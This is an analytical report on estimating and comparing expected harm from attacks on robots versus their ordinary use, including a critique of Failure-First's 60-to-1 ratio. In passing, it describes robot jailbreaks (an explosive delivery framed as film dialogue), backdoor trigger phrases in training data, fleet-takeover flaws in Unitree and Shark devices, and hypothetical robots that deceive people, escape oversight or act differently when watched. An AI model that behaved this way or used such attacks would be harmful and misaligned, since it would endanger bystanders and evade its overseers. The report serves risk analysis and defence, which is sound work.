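# Expected harm from attacks on robots and from their ordinary use: how the two are estimated and compared

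## What an expected-harm calculation for robots contains

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a delivery drone. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as the overlap between classical robots, many of which cannot reason about their tasks, and AI agents, many of which have no body. They concede that the name is partly marketing. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use the title's term for much the same machines, which they describe as working in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a model picks an action, a controller turns it into motor commands, and the resulting movement changes what the sensors measure next.

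Robots can hurt people when someone attacks them, for instance by tricking a robot's controlling model into ignoring its safety rules. They can also hurt people during normal work, when a sensor fails, the model misjudges a load, or a worker gives a reasonable order at a bad moment. Estimates of which matters more vary widely. *The Biggest Threat to Robot Safety* (2026), from Failure First, a project that tests how AI models fail, puts the expected harm from ordinary use at perhaps 60 times that from attacks. Other analysts doubt that anyone can give attacks a usable probability.

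To compare the harm from attacks on robots with the harm from their ordinary use, an analyst has to express both in the same quantity. This is usually expected harm, the average amount of harm over a stated period.

### The formula and a worked example

For each type of event, an analyst multiplies three terms and then adds up the results:

**Expected harm = Σ (event rate × probability of harm given the event × severity)**

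The event rate is how often a given type of event happens. The probability of harm given the event is the share of those events that end in injury, damage or another stated loss. Severity is the average size of the harm when harm occurs.

The idea comes from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard that defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, treat multiplication as only the most straightforward of several readings. Like the formula above, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the probability into how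 often something sets off a chain of events and how likely that chain is to end in harm. The split is useful for robots because the two numbers usually come from different evidence. An incident log may be enough to estimate how often robots drop things, but estimating how often a dropped object lands on someone's foot usually takes other data.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 warehouse robots. All the figures below are invented to make the arithmetic easy. One unit of severity stands for one moderate injury.

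| Type of event | Events a year | Share causing harm | Severity | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 400 | 2% | 1 | 8 units |
| Attack | 2 | 5% | 20 | 2 units |

The fleet's total expected harm is 10 units a year, and ordinary operation accounts for four times as much of it as attacks do. A single attack carries 1 unit of expected harm (5% of 20), compared with 0.02 for a single unintentional event. Attacks are therefore 50 times worse per event, but they are also 200 times rarer, which gives the ratio of four. Anyone who disputes that ratio has to dispute at least one of the six numbers used to calculate it.

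These figures are gross, meaning they don't subtract the injuries that human forklift drivers would cause doing the same work. A company deciding whether to buy the robots would want the difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this kind of subtraction for attacks carried out with AI's help. It multiplies attack volume, success probability and harm per success, then subtracts the harm that the same kind of attack would cause without AI.

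### Units

An event rate needs a denominator, such as robot-years, robot-hours or instructions. The fleet's 400 unintentional events a year are 0.4 events per robot-year. If each robot works 4,000 hours a year, the same events amount to one per 10,000 robot-hours, and if each robot also receives one instruction a minute, one per 600,000 instructions. Attack and accident rates can be compared directly only if they have the same denominator.

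Failure First's *The Unintentional Adversary* measures attacks per operating hour but dangerous situations as a share of instructions, and converts between the two by assuming one instruction a minute. With one instruction every ten minutes, the hourly rate of dangerous instructions would fall to a tenth while the attack rate stayed the same. There may also be no fixed conversion between the units. Running a second shift roughly doubles the number of instructions, but it may not double the number of people who want to attack the company.

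It is easy to make a mistake when converting a failure rate per hour of use into a rate per year. Murray and colleagues, for example, cite the US rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft's safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and give this as one catastrophe every 114,155 aircraft-years. That figure is a billion divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a calendar year, so it assumes the aircraft is always flying. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the answer is about 333,000 aircraft-years.

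The middle term is a share, so it has no unit, but its value depends on what counts as the event. Gasiola and colleagues compare it to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which might mean that it rains on 40% of such days or that it rains for 40% of the day. In the invented fleet, the chance that a given unintentional event hurts someone is 2%. The chance that at least one of the year's 400 events hurts someone is above 99.9%, if the events are independent. Both figures are correct, but a manufacturer that wants to look safe will prefer to quote the 2%, a kind of selective reading that Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

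Severity needs a unit that covers every harm in the sum, and choosing one is partly a moral decision. For example, an attack of severity 20 could be one that causes twenty moderate injuries, or one that causes a single death which somebody has decided to count as twenty. Money is a common unit, though Gasiola and colleagues note that it suits some harms (lost property) much better than others (lost freedom of expression). They suggest ranking harms from mild to grave where no price makes sense. Ranking works for sorting systems into legal categories but not in the formula, because a rank shows which of two harms is worse without showing by how much.

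The severity scale and the probability of harm must also use the same definition of harm. If the company starts counting bruises as harm, the share of events that cause harm goes up and the average severity goes down. An analyst who updates only the share will calculate a higher expected harm even though the warehouse is no more dangerous than before.

### RAND's version for terrorism

Analysts of deliberate attacks reached the same three-part form two decades ago. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis, Andrew Morral and colleagues at the American policy research institute, dealt with how the US government should divide security grants among cities. People kept arguing past each other, because some meant by "risk" that terrorists wanted to hit a city, others that its infrastructure was exposed, and others that an attack there would kill many people. The monograph gave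 each of these its own definition:

- **Threat** is the probability that a specific target suffers a specific kind of attack during a specified period.
- **Vulnerability** is the probability that damage results, given that the attack occurs.
- **Consequence** is the expected size of the damage, given that the attack occurs and causes damage.

Risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A hotel and a fortified military base might face the same threat from a car bomb, but the hotel is more vulnerable. RAND assesses vulnerability separately for deaths, injuries and property damage. It leaves how to weigh these harms against each other to open political debate, because it holds that no calculation can settle the question.

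Vulnerability and consequence carry over to robots directly, as the probability of harm given the event and as severity. Threat has to change from a probability to a rate, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the invented fleet suffers two attacks a year. If attacks arrive independently and at random, the probability of at least one in a year is about 86%. Using 0.86 in the formula instead of the rate of 2 would understate the expected harm from attacks by more than half. For a target attacked once in a century, the two numbers are almost the same, so either can be used.

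The meaning of "threat" also varies between sources. FEMA, the US disaster agency, takes its definitions from a 2010 government lexicon, in which a threat can be natural or man-made, so a flood would qualify. RAND uses the term only where a person or organisation has both the intent and the capability to do damage.

### What counts as one attack

"Two attacks a year" is ambiguous because people count attacks at different stages. A *probe* is a search for weaknesses, such as scanning a robot's network connection or trying a few odd prompts. An *attempt* is an effort to make the robot misbehave or to do harm with it. A *successful compromise* is an attempt that gains control of the robot or makes it misbehave. A *harmful attack* is one that results in injury, damage or another stated loss.

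Computer security has had the same problem. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* uses the example of a website that attackers try to knock offline, and separates the likelihood of an attack from the probability that the attack causes downtime. The US standards body NIST has distinct terms for the two in its guide to risk assessment, but the FAIR Institute's writer finds some of that terminology confusing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also splits the rate of attacks into the number of people who would try and how often each tries in a year.

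In the invented fleet, the two attacks a year are attempts. Suppose also that attackers make 200 probes a year and that half of the attempts succeed. The calculation can then start at any stage:

| Event counted | Events a year | Share ending in harm | Severity | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 200 | 0.05% | 20 | 2 units |
| Attempt | 2 | 5% | 20 | 2 units |
| Successful compromise | 1 | 10% | 20 | 2 units |
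| Harmful attack | 0.1 | 100% | 20 | 2 units |

The result is the same each time because the share changes along with the count. Combining the number of probes with the share for attempts would give 200 units, which is a hundred times too many and far more than the 8 units from ordinary operation. This mistake is easy to make with real data because network logs record probes. Laboratory tests produce the opposite mismatch. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve whatever result they defined, which may be no more than a model agreeing to a forbidden request. This rate gives some information about how often attempts become compromises but little about how often compromises cause injuries.

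### Adversarial and unintentional events

An adversarial event is one that someone causes in order to make the robot misbehave or to use it to do harm. An unintentional event is a dangerous one that nobody intended. US homeland-security vocabulary makes a similar distinction. The IADC Lexicon's *Intentional Hazard* reproduces a definition based on deliberate or planned action, and *Appendix E Glossary* gives "negligence, error, or unintended failure" as the sources of an accidental hazard. Carelessness is therefore unintentional, as when a worker tells a robot to skip a check because the truck is waiting.

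One kind of unintentional event is a contextually dangerous instruction, an ordinary instruction that is harmful only because of the physical situation in which the robot carries it out. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water, which makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Most events fall clearly on one side. Three kinds do not.

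*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of misuse, from a user who makes a mildly unsafe request to see whether the robot complies, to an attacker who tries to turn it into a weapon. The paper classes everyone in this range as an adversarial actor. That fits the definition above, since the curious user does want the robot to misbehave, but this user doesn't want to hurt anyone, and the typical severity is probably much lower. It makes sense to give these events their own row in the sum, because a severity averaged across them and sabotage would be accurate for neither.

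An attacker can set up a hazard and wait for it to cause harm. Sinha and colleagues discuss one attack that edits warning signs out of a robot's camera images, so that the robot enters a dangerous area, and another that plants a hidden trigger phrase in the model's training data, so that the phrase later switches off safe behaviour. In either case, the person who gives the final instruction may be innocent, but the event is still adversarial because someone caused it on purpose. An incident report may well describe an ordinary order followed by an accident, in which case any count of attacks that relies on such reports will be too low.

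**An AI system may pursue a harmful aim that nobody gave it.** Sinha and colleagues consider robots that gather resources, deceive people or escape oversight because doing so helps with their assigned task. They call this misalignment and treat it as a separate category from adversarial actors and dangerous surroundings. Perlo and colleagues put misaligned behaviour under accidental harm. This report also groups it with unintentional events, because no person intends the outcome, but the fit is poor. Sinha and colleagues raise the possibility of a robot that behaves differently around human observers, which a mechanical fault such as a worn gripper does not do. Past accident rates would be a weak guide to the harm such a robot might cause.

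How these cases are classified doesn't affect the total, but it can change the comparison considerably. If 50 of the fleet's 400 unintentional events turn out to be users testing limits, with the same 2% chance of harm and the same severity of 1, reclassifying them moves 1 unit of expected harm a year out of the unintentional category. The fleet's total is still 10 units a year, but the split changes from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3, and the ratio drops from 4 to about 2.3.

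### What an average hides

The formula produces an average, so very different situations can give the same result. A fleet that causes about eight moderate injuries every year has an expected harm of 8 units, and so does a fleet that has a 1% chance each year of a disaster of severity 800 and otherwise hurts nobody. The first fleet's yearly total will usually stay within a few units of 8, while the second's has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 80 units.

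A short record of the second fleet will therefore be misleading. The fleet has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without an injury, and a simple count of past harm would then give an expected harm of zero.

Multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor, which Gasiola and colleagues call a blind spot. They argue that the AI Act's approach is, in effect, to consider severity first and probability second. RAND acknowledges this weakness but uses the average anyway, partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of extreme cases depend heavily on assumptions when there is little history to check them against. Another option is to report more than the average. Murray and colleagues simulate many possible outcomes and report the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given amount. In the two fleets above, the probability of more than 500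 units of harm in a year is practically zero for one and 1% for the other.

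## The case that ordinary use causes most of the harm

Failure-First, a project Adrian Wedd runs from Tasmania, argues in a series of reports and posts from 2026 that people who use robots normally cause far more expected harm than people who attack them. A working robot takes instructions all day, and Failure-First estimates that ordinary instructions outnumber attackers' by at least 10,000 to 1, a ratio it considers conservative. A small share of the ordinary instructions will be dangerous in the situation where they are given, and software that looks for malicious instructions won't catch these, because the people giving them mean no harm. So even if a typical accident does much less damage than a typical attack, accidents could do more damage in total.

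### Ordinary instructions in dangerous places

The project's main example is an autonomous forklift. A warehouse manager who is behind on deliveries tells it to "skip the pre-lift stability check and load directly." Without the check, the forklift lifts an unevenly loaded pallet. Failure-First contrasts the manager with a hacker, who would have to get past the model's safety training, the limits on the robot's actions and the physical interlocks to make the forklift misbehave.

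This example is imperfect because the order mentions skipping a safety check, which a fairly simple text filter could look for. A Failure-First post from May 2026 has better examples, in which nothing in the wording of the order reveals the danger. In one, a worker asks a robot to stack one more box on a pallet that is already at its safe height limit. In another, a mine operator tells a haul truck to continue on its route while a maintenance crew is working further along it.

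A filter that reads only the text can't separate the safe version of "stack one more box" from the dangerous one, since the words are the same in both. This logical argument needs no experiment, and it is much stronger than the data Failure-First offers to support it. Failure-First's automated grader labelled 45% of the responses in scenarios of this kind as answers to harmless requests, but Failure-First reports a sample of just 20 responses. The grader was also a small language model, and Failure-First found that it wrongly flagged about 31% of 39 harmless responses.

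This argument applies only to filters that read text. A robot with cameras could in principle notice the maintenance crew, and Failure-First's main recommendation is to build systems that check the surroundings no matter who gives the order.

Researchers outside the project agree that ordinary instructions can be dangerous in some contexts. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a paper in *Science Robotics* by researchers from Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. The paper's senior author, George Pappas, says robots need the judgment to recognise when the contents of a room make a reasonable request dangerous. The researchers also worry about attacks, and cite a case in which someone persuaded a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive by phrasing the instructions as film dialogue. They don't rank one danger above the other, so their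 agreement doesn't extend to the ratio between the two harms.

### The comparison with aviation

Failure-First compares these accidents with controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into ground they can't see. According to the project, this was once the leading cause of deaths in aviation. The decision to keep descending was routine, and it was fatal only because the ground was closer than the crew thought. Screening pilots for bad intent wouldn't have prevented these crashes. The ground proximity warning system monitors how close the terrain is and sounds an alarm whatever the crew intends. Failure-First credits it with cutting deaths from such crashes by more than 90%.

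The comparison is more useful for choosing a remedy than for estimating the ratio of harm from ordinary use to harm from attacks. It shows that competent people with working equipment can cause many deaths without any attacker, but not how often anyone attacks a robot. The remedy may also not transfer easily to robots. A ground alarm has to detect only one kind of hazard, while a warehouse robot would have to detect people, flames, unstable loads and much else, as Failure-First acknowledges.

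Australian mines are a closer parallel. Failure-First describes "interaction incidents", in which an autonomous vehicle works as designed but meets something its designers didn't plan for, such as a person in an unexpected place or equipment left on a haul road. Records of these incidents could be used to estimate how often ordinary operation turns dangerous, but the public reports don't separate autonomous machines from human-operated ones in enough detail to calculate a rate.

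### The calculation

Failure-First turns the argument into numbers in its Report 101, which compares two hourly rates for a single robot:

**Attack rate = attempts per hour × attack success rate**

**Ordinary-use rate = instructions per hour × share contextually dangerous × share the robot fails to refuse**

The project calls the following inputs conservative:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 0.01 an hour (one per 100 operating hours) |
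| Attack success rate | 10% |
| Ordinary instructions | 60 an hour |
| Share of instructions that are contextually dangerous | 1% |
| Share of dangerous instructions the robot refuses | 90% when freshly started |

If there are 0.01 attempted attacks an hour and 10% succeed, there is one successful attack every 1,000 hours, or 0.001 an hour. If the robot receives 60 instructions an hour in ordinary use and 1% are dangerous, it receives 0.6 dangerous instructions an hour. It refuses 90% of these and carries out the rest, which is 0.06 an hour, or about one every 17 hours. Dividing 0.06 by 0.001 gives the ratio of 60 to 1.

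In this calculation, 10% of attacks succeed and the robot misses 10% of dangerous instructions. These equal rates cancel out, so the ratio is 0.6 dangerous instructions an hour divided by 0.01 attacks an hour, or 60. Failure-First has tested more than 200 AI models, but those tests don't affect the ratio as long as the two rates are equal. The ratio then depends on how often people give instructions, what share of those instructions are dangerous and how often attacks occur, none of which the project has measured.

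The assumption that robots refuse 90% of contextually dangerous instructions also seems inconsistent with the rest of the argument, which holds that current safety systems can barely detect this kind of danger. The assumption favors the opposing case because it lowers the estimate of harm from ordinary use. A Failure-First news item of 9 May 2026 reports that AI systems refused fewer than 10% of hazards in SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks for embodied AI. If robots refused only 10%, the estimated ratio of harm from ordinary use to harm from attacks would be 540 to 1.

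### The 1.6% ceiling

If a successful attack and a dangerous instruction that the robot carries out do the same amount of harm, 60 of every 61 units of expected harm come from ordinary use and 1 comes from attacks. Stopping every attack would therefore reduce the total by only about 1.6%. Failure-First considers a safety team that cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 0.1%. This hundredfold improvement lowers total expected harm from 61 units to 60.01, which is also a reduction of about 1.6%.

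The ratio of expected harm from ordinary use to expected harm from attacks rises from 60 to 6,000, because attacks have become a hundred times less successful and ordinary use hasn't changed. Failure-First calls this the "safety improvement paradox". The name is a bit dramatic, since reducing the smaller of two numbers always raises the ratio between them. Nobody is worse off, and the project notes that the absolute risk from attacks still falls. The project also draws conclusions about safety budgets, which need more than this ratio to support them.

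### Does safety wear off during a shift?

The calculation so far describes a freshly started robot, but Failure-First also expects robots to become less safe as they work. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, and a robot's model accumulates them from instructions, sensor summaries and logs. The project hypothesizes that this routine material gradually dilutes the safety instructions at the beginning of the text. It defines the *context half-life* as the number of tokens after which the model obeys those instructions half as often.

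In the calculation, the 90% refusal rate decays exponentially with a time constant of five hours:

**Refusal rate after t hours = 90% × e^(−t/5)**

After five hours the robot refuses about 33% of dangerous instructions, and after eight hours about 18%. As refusals fall, the rate of harm from ordinary use rises from 0.06 an hour towards 0.6, and the ratio of ordinary-use harm to attack harm rises from 60 towards 600. Averaged over an eight-hour shift, the ratio is about 330 to 1.

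Failure-First gets the five hours by dividing a half-life of 20,000 tokens by 4,000 tokens an hour, for a warehouse robot with a model of 7 billion parameters. That half-life is too long, because the Failure-First report that introduced it predicts 8,000 to 16,000 tokens for a model of that size. The calculation also treats five hours as the half-life, but in this formula compliance falls to 37% of its starting value in that time and reaches half after only about 3.5 hours. The two mistakes happen to offset each other, because 3.5 hours at 4,000 tokens an hour is about 14,000 tokens, which is within the predicted range. That range is itself a crude estimate, and the project had no experimental data to support it.

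A small experiment by Failure-First didn't show steady decay. The testers inserted different amounts of routine text between the safety instructions and a harmful request, with five trials at each length. The model complied in four of five trials with no added text, two of five at each of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and four of five at 15,000. The project says the pattern may be noise because there were so few trials. It also suggests that compliance rose at 15,000 tokens because the text overflowed the model's 4,096-token memory and pushed the safety instructions out. But 8,000 tokens also overflows that memory, and compliance there was no higher than at 500.

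Better evidence for decay comes from *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, which reports 4,416 trials on 12 language models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with rules that required the model to do something stayed at 100%. Many safety rules for robots are prohibitions, so this is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't give an hourly failure rate for a robotic forklift.

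Even if safety wears off, it is unclear why only ordinary instructions would become more dangerous. Failure-First holds the attack success rate at 10% throughout the shift, although its report on the half-life predicts that attacks get easier as safety instructions fade. If the robot became equally bad at resisting both, the safety terms would still cancel out and the ratio would stay at 60 all day.

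### Actions are not injuries

Failure-First calls 0.001 the number of "adversarial harms per hour", but this attack rate counts attacks that achieve what the testers defined as success. The ordinary-use rate counts dangerous instructions that the robot carries out. Neither rate counts harm, because an injury also requires someone to be in the way, such as under a pallet when it falls.

The difference is obvious at the scale of a fleet. Take 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year. At the project's rates for freshly started robots, they would carry out 240,000 contextually dangerous instructions a year and suffer 4,000 successful attacks. If each of those events injured somebody, the operator would have about 670 injuries a day. So the great majority must end without injury, and the calculation has no term for the share that don't. (Actual injury records are a separate source of evidence,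 and they don't depend on this model.)

The 60-to-1 ratio also leaves out severity, which amounts to treating attacks and ordinary use as equally severe. Failure-First acknowledges this as a limitation, but the omission is surprising because the project's own reports describe attacks as more severe, since attackers aim for maximum impact. Failure-First's Report 115 does include severity, but only in an inequality without numbers. It concludes that ordinary use could still cause more expected harm because it is so much more frequent.

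Attacks and ordinary use have the same expected harm if a successful attack is 60 times as severe as a dangerous instruction carried out, and equally likely to cause harm. A smaller difference in severity would be enough if attacks were more likely to hurt someone. For example, the expected harm would also be equal if a successful attack were six times as likely to cause harm and did ten times as much harm when it did.

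The 1.6% ceiling rises in the same way. If attacks were 20 times as severe, ordinary use would cause only three times as much expected harm as attacks, and stopping every attack would remove 25% of the total. At 60 times, it would remove half. Whether attacks on robots are likely to be that severe depends on attackers and shared software, and the project's model provides no evidence about it.

### How far the ratio moves

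Failure-First claims that ordinary use causes most of the harm "under any plausible parameter values" and that this conclusion holds even with changes of an order of magnitude. The table below shows the results for different inputs, with severity kept equal. Each row applies to a robot that has just been started, and the yearly attack figures assume 4,000 working hours.

| Inputs | Ordinary use, per hour | Attacks, per hour | Ratio | Harm removed by stopping every attack |
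|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's base case | 0.06 | 0.001 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 42.9% attack success rate | 0.06 | 0.0043 | 14 to 1 | 6.7% |
| 1 attack attempt a year | 0.06 | 0.000025 | 2,400 to 1 | 0.04% |
| 100 attack attempts a year | 0.06 | 0.0025 | 24 to 1 | 4% |
| One instruction every ten minutes | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 to 1 | 14% |
| One instruction every ten minutes, 0.1% dangerous | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.6 to 1 | 63% |
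| The project's "extremely conservative" case | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 to 1 | 91% |

The claim about orders of magnitude holds when only one input changes. A tenfold change in any single input still leaves the expected harm from ordinary use at least 6 times that from attacks. The claim fails when two inputs change at once in ways that lower this ratio, as in the sixth row. The project has measured none of the inputs that drive the ratio, so two of them could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten.

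The 42.9% in the second row comes from 91 responses that Failure-First graded in its own tests of attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The base case uses 10% because leading chatbots resist most standard attacks, but the models that control robots may be much weaker. The 42.9% is probably inflated, though, because the grader tends to flag harmless responses. A weak model would presumably also miss more instructions that are dangerous in context, and if it missed 42.9% of those, the ratio would return to 60. The ratio therefore falls to 14 only if a robot that often gives in to attacks is still good at noticing danger around it.

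The project also made its own estimate of attack attempts, suggesting 1 to 100 "probes" per system a year by analogy with computer security. Many probes never become attempts, so this part of the calculation probably overstates the harm from attacks.

In the last row, ordinary use never overtakes attacks, although Failure-First says it does. The row assumes one instruction an hour, of which 0.1% are dangerous, and is meant to show that ordinary use causes more harm even on assumptions that heavily favour attacks. Attacks start with a tenfold lead, which the project says ordinary use overcomes within the first half-life, as the robot's safety wears off. But even a robot that refused nothing would carry out only 0.001 dangerous instructions an hour, which is exactly the attack rate, so the ordinary-use rate can only approach that level as safety declines. Over an eight-hour shift, attacks would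 still account for nearly twice as many events.

Report 101 introduces this comparison as a way to find the "deployment risk inversion point", the moment in a robot's working day when ordinary use becomes the bigger danger. Neither of its two worked examples has such a point, because ordinary use is the bigger danger from the start in the base case and never becomes so in the conservative case. Values between the two do produce one. For example, with one instruction an hour and 0.5% of instructions dangerous, ordinary use would start at half the attack rate and exceed it after about 35 minutes, provided that attacks got no easier.

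The project's condition for attacks to dominate contains a similar error, because it leaves out the share of dangerous instructions that the robot refuses. With the base-case inputs, the stated condition would require more than 6 attack attempts an hour. The correct figure for a freshly started robot is 0.6 an hour, or one every 100 minutes. That is still a very high rate of attack on one robot, so ordinary use still causes most of the harm in the base case by a wide margin. A lower estimate of how often ordinary instructions are dangerous would weaken that conclusion more than this correction does.

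### Where the numbers come from

The weakest input is the assumption that 1% of instructions are contextually dangerous. Failure-First says its scenario analysis informed this figure but also lists the lack of any empirical estimate among its limitations. Scenarios written to be dangerous can show that a hazard is possible, but not how often it comes up in a warehouse. At one instruction a minute, 1% means each robot receives about five dangerous instructions in an eight-hour shift. That may happen in some workplaces, but in one that packs foam, the true share could easily be a hundredth of the assumed 1%, which would bring the ratio below 1.

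Failure-First describes the 60-to-1 ratio as "a model output, not a measurement" and knows of no publicly documented accident of the kind it predicts. Nearly all its tests gave a model text and graded the text that came back, with a small robot car as the main exception. The project notes that it tested robot-control scenarios mostly on models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, while it expects production robots to use models several times larger. It also says that other groups need to replicate its findings.

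Wedd is the only human on the team, so "one research group" may overstate how many people have checked the figures. According to Failure-First's team page, the analysts with names like Clara and River are sessions of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to which Wedd has given different roles. He sets the direction, reviews the findings and takes responsibility for what the project publishes. The ratio of 60 appears in at least half a dozen of the project's reports and posts, but they all repeat or build on the calculation in Report 101, so the repetition adds no evidence. An outside reviewer would probably have caught the error in the conservative case.

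Failure-First publishes this work on its own website and says that a paper was in preparation for the AIES 2026 conference. The project also sells services, including penetration tests, safety audits and advice for insurers. *Introducing Structured Safety Assessments for Embodied AI* lists prices from AUD 5,000 for a quick scan to AUD 50,000 for help preparing for certification. It isn't obvious which way this commercial interest would bias the work. The packages mainly consist of testing against attacks, the danger that the project ranks second, and Failure-First admits that its work has mostly addressed the 1.6%. However, it also sells audits of humanoid robots, and a widely quoted claim about a neglected danger is good publicity for anyone in that business.

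People could measure the missing base rate. Failure-First proposes searching Australian and American workplace-safety records for accidents in which equipment worked normally but the surroundings made its operation dangerous. Most of those accidents would involve human operators or older kinds of automation, which may respond differently from a robot that interprets spoken orders. The project also proposes showing its scenarios to people who work in mines, warehouses and hospitals, without mentioning attacks, and asking how often each situation arises. Even rough answers would improve on the assumed 1%.

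## The case that attacks could cause more harm, because of severity and shared software

Failure-First's 60-to-1 estimate rests on the assumption that a successful attack is no worse than an ordinary accident, and there are two main reasons to reject it. Attackers can choose when to act and whom to hurt, so an attack may be more likely than an accident to injure someone, and to injure them badly. Robots from one manufacturer also tend to run the same software, so a single flaw may let an attacker take over thousands of them. Even rare attacks could do more harm on average than accidents that happen every week, if a very small share of those attacks take over a whole fleet.

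### What attackers can choose

Most dangerous events in a warehouse hurt nobody because nobody is in the way. Suppose a worker spends five minutes of an eight-hour shift under a forklift's raised load, which is about 1% of the time. If a fault makes the forklift drop the load at a random moment, there is about a 1% chance that it lands on the worker. An attacker who can watch through the forklift's camera can wait for those five minutes, which raises the chance to nearly 100%. The expected harm per event goes up a hundredfold even though the load is no heavier. (This advantage belongs in the probability of harm. An analyst who also raises the severity because of it has counted it twice.)

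Outsiders can sometimes get that kind of view. *Hacking Embodied AI*, an analysis by Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, describes a flaw in the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw could let attackers find these robots anywhere in the world and watch live video from any that were online.

Attackers may also be able to stop people from intervening. When a robot develops a fault, a worker can usually press stop or take over the controls. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. One flaw would let an intruder on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE published the flaws and listed no fix.

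Companies normally investigate an accident and try to prevent the next one, but an attacker who finds a method that works will want to reuse it at other sites, and can do so until somebody closes the flaw. That may take a long time if every customer has to act separately. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people, released a fix in 2026 for a serious flaw in all earlier versions of its PolyScope 5 software. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that the fix protects customers only after they install it. But it also says that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of attacks using the flaw, and that company firewalls usually keep outsiders away from these robots.

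### How one flaw can reach a whole fleet

A fleet compromise is a single attack that takes control of many robots because they share software, a model or a cloud service. It requires a weakness shared by many robots and a way to reach them all. The Universal Robots flaw mostly did not meet the second requirement, because an attacker would have had to get inside each factory's network.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless system that owners use to set up Unitree's robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control. The robots all relied on the same built-in secret keys, so a method that worked on one would work on the others. The researchers warned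 that an infected robot could infect its neighbours without further help from the attacker. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

One flaw affected both Unitree's humanoids and its robot dogs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes this to their shared firmware design, wireless set-up and cloud service. A weakness in one product line is therefore relevant to the other.

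The published demonstration only made a robot restart. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real-world spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots. Bluetooth's short range would also limit spread, so an infection could cross a crowded warehouse but wouldn't reach one in another city unless someone moved an infected robot there or the attacker had another route.

In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid. He said that the attack could spread between robots, but Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he tested this on only two robots in one room. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed whether other models were vulnerable. Unitree responded better than it had in 2025, when it stopped answering the researchers who had found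 the earlier flaw. This time it closed part of the flaw before Laflamme published, and he praised its security team. Similar flaws keep appearing, but attackers may now have less time to exploit them.

Distance matters much less when robots share a cloud service. A researcher called tokay0 found that someone with the credentials from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reports that he saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one region within 24 hours, and that about 673,000 of them responded in a way that suggested they could accept such commands. He took control of only one vacuum, using another, and had bought both himself. An attacker would also have needed physical access to a vacuum to get started. The potential reach was still far greater than Bluetooth allows.

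SharkNinja, the manufacturer, learned of the problem in March 2026 and fixed it by 20 July. Owners didn't have to install anything because the company made the change in its cloud service. A shared service can therefore also help defenders, since it lets the manufacturer protect every robot at once.

Attackers could also reach many robots through updates and shared models. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an embodied AI system into four layers. The top layer contains the update system, the cloud computers that train models and the data links between a fleet and its shared model. Someone who controlled the update system could send malicious software to every robot as if it were a routine improvement. Sinha and colleagues add that many robot models are too large to run on the robot itself, so the robot depends on a connection to a remote computer, which an attacker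 might tamper with. A robot model can also inherit a hidden trigger phrase from the language model its developers built it on, so robots from different manufacturers could have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues are discussing hypothetical systems here, so this is evidence that such attacks could happen but not of how often they do.

### Adding a fleet compromise to the example

The invented fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots had 8 units of expected harm a year from ordinary use and 2 from attacks that each involved a single robot. Suppose the fleet also suffers one fleet compromise every 20 years, that each compromise has a 10% chance of causing harm, and that the harm, when it occurs, averages two units per robot.

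| Type of event | Events a year | Share causing harm | Severity | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 400 | 2% | 1 | 8 units |
| Attack on one robot | 2 | 5% | 20 | 2 units |
| Fleet compromise | 0.05 | 10% | 2,000 | 10 units |

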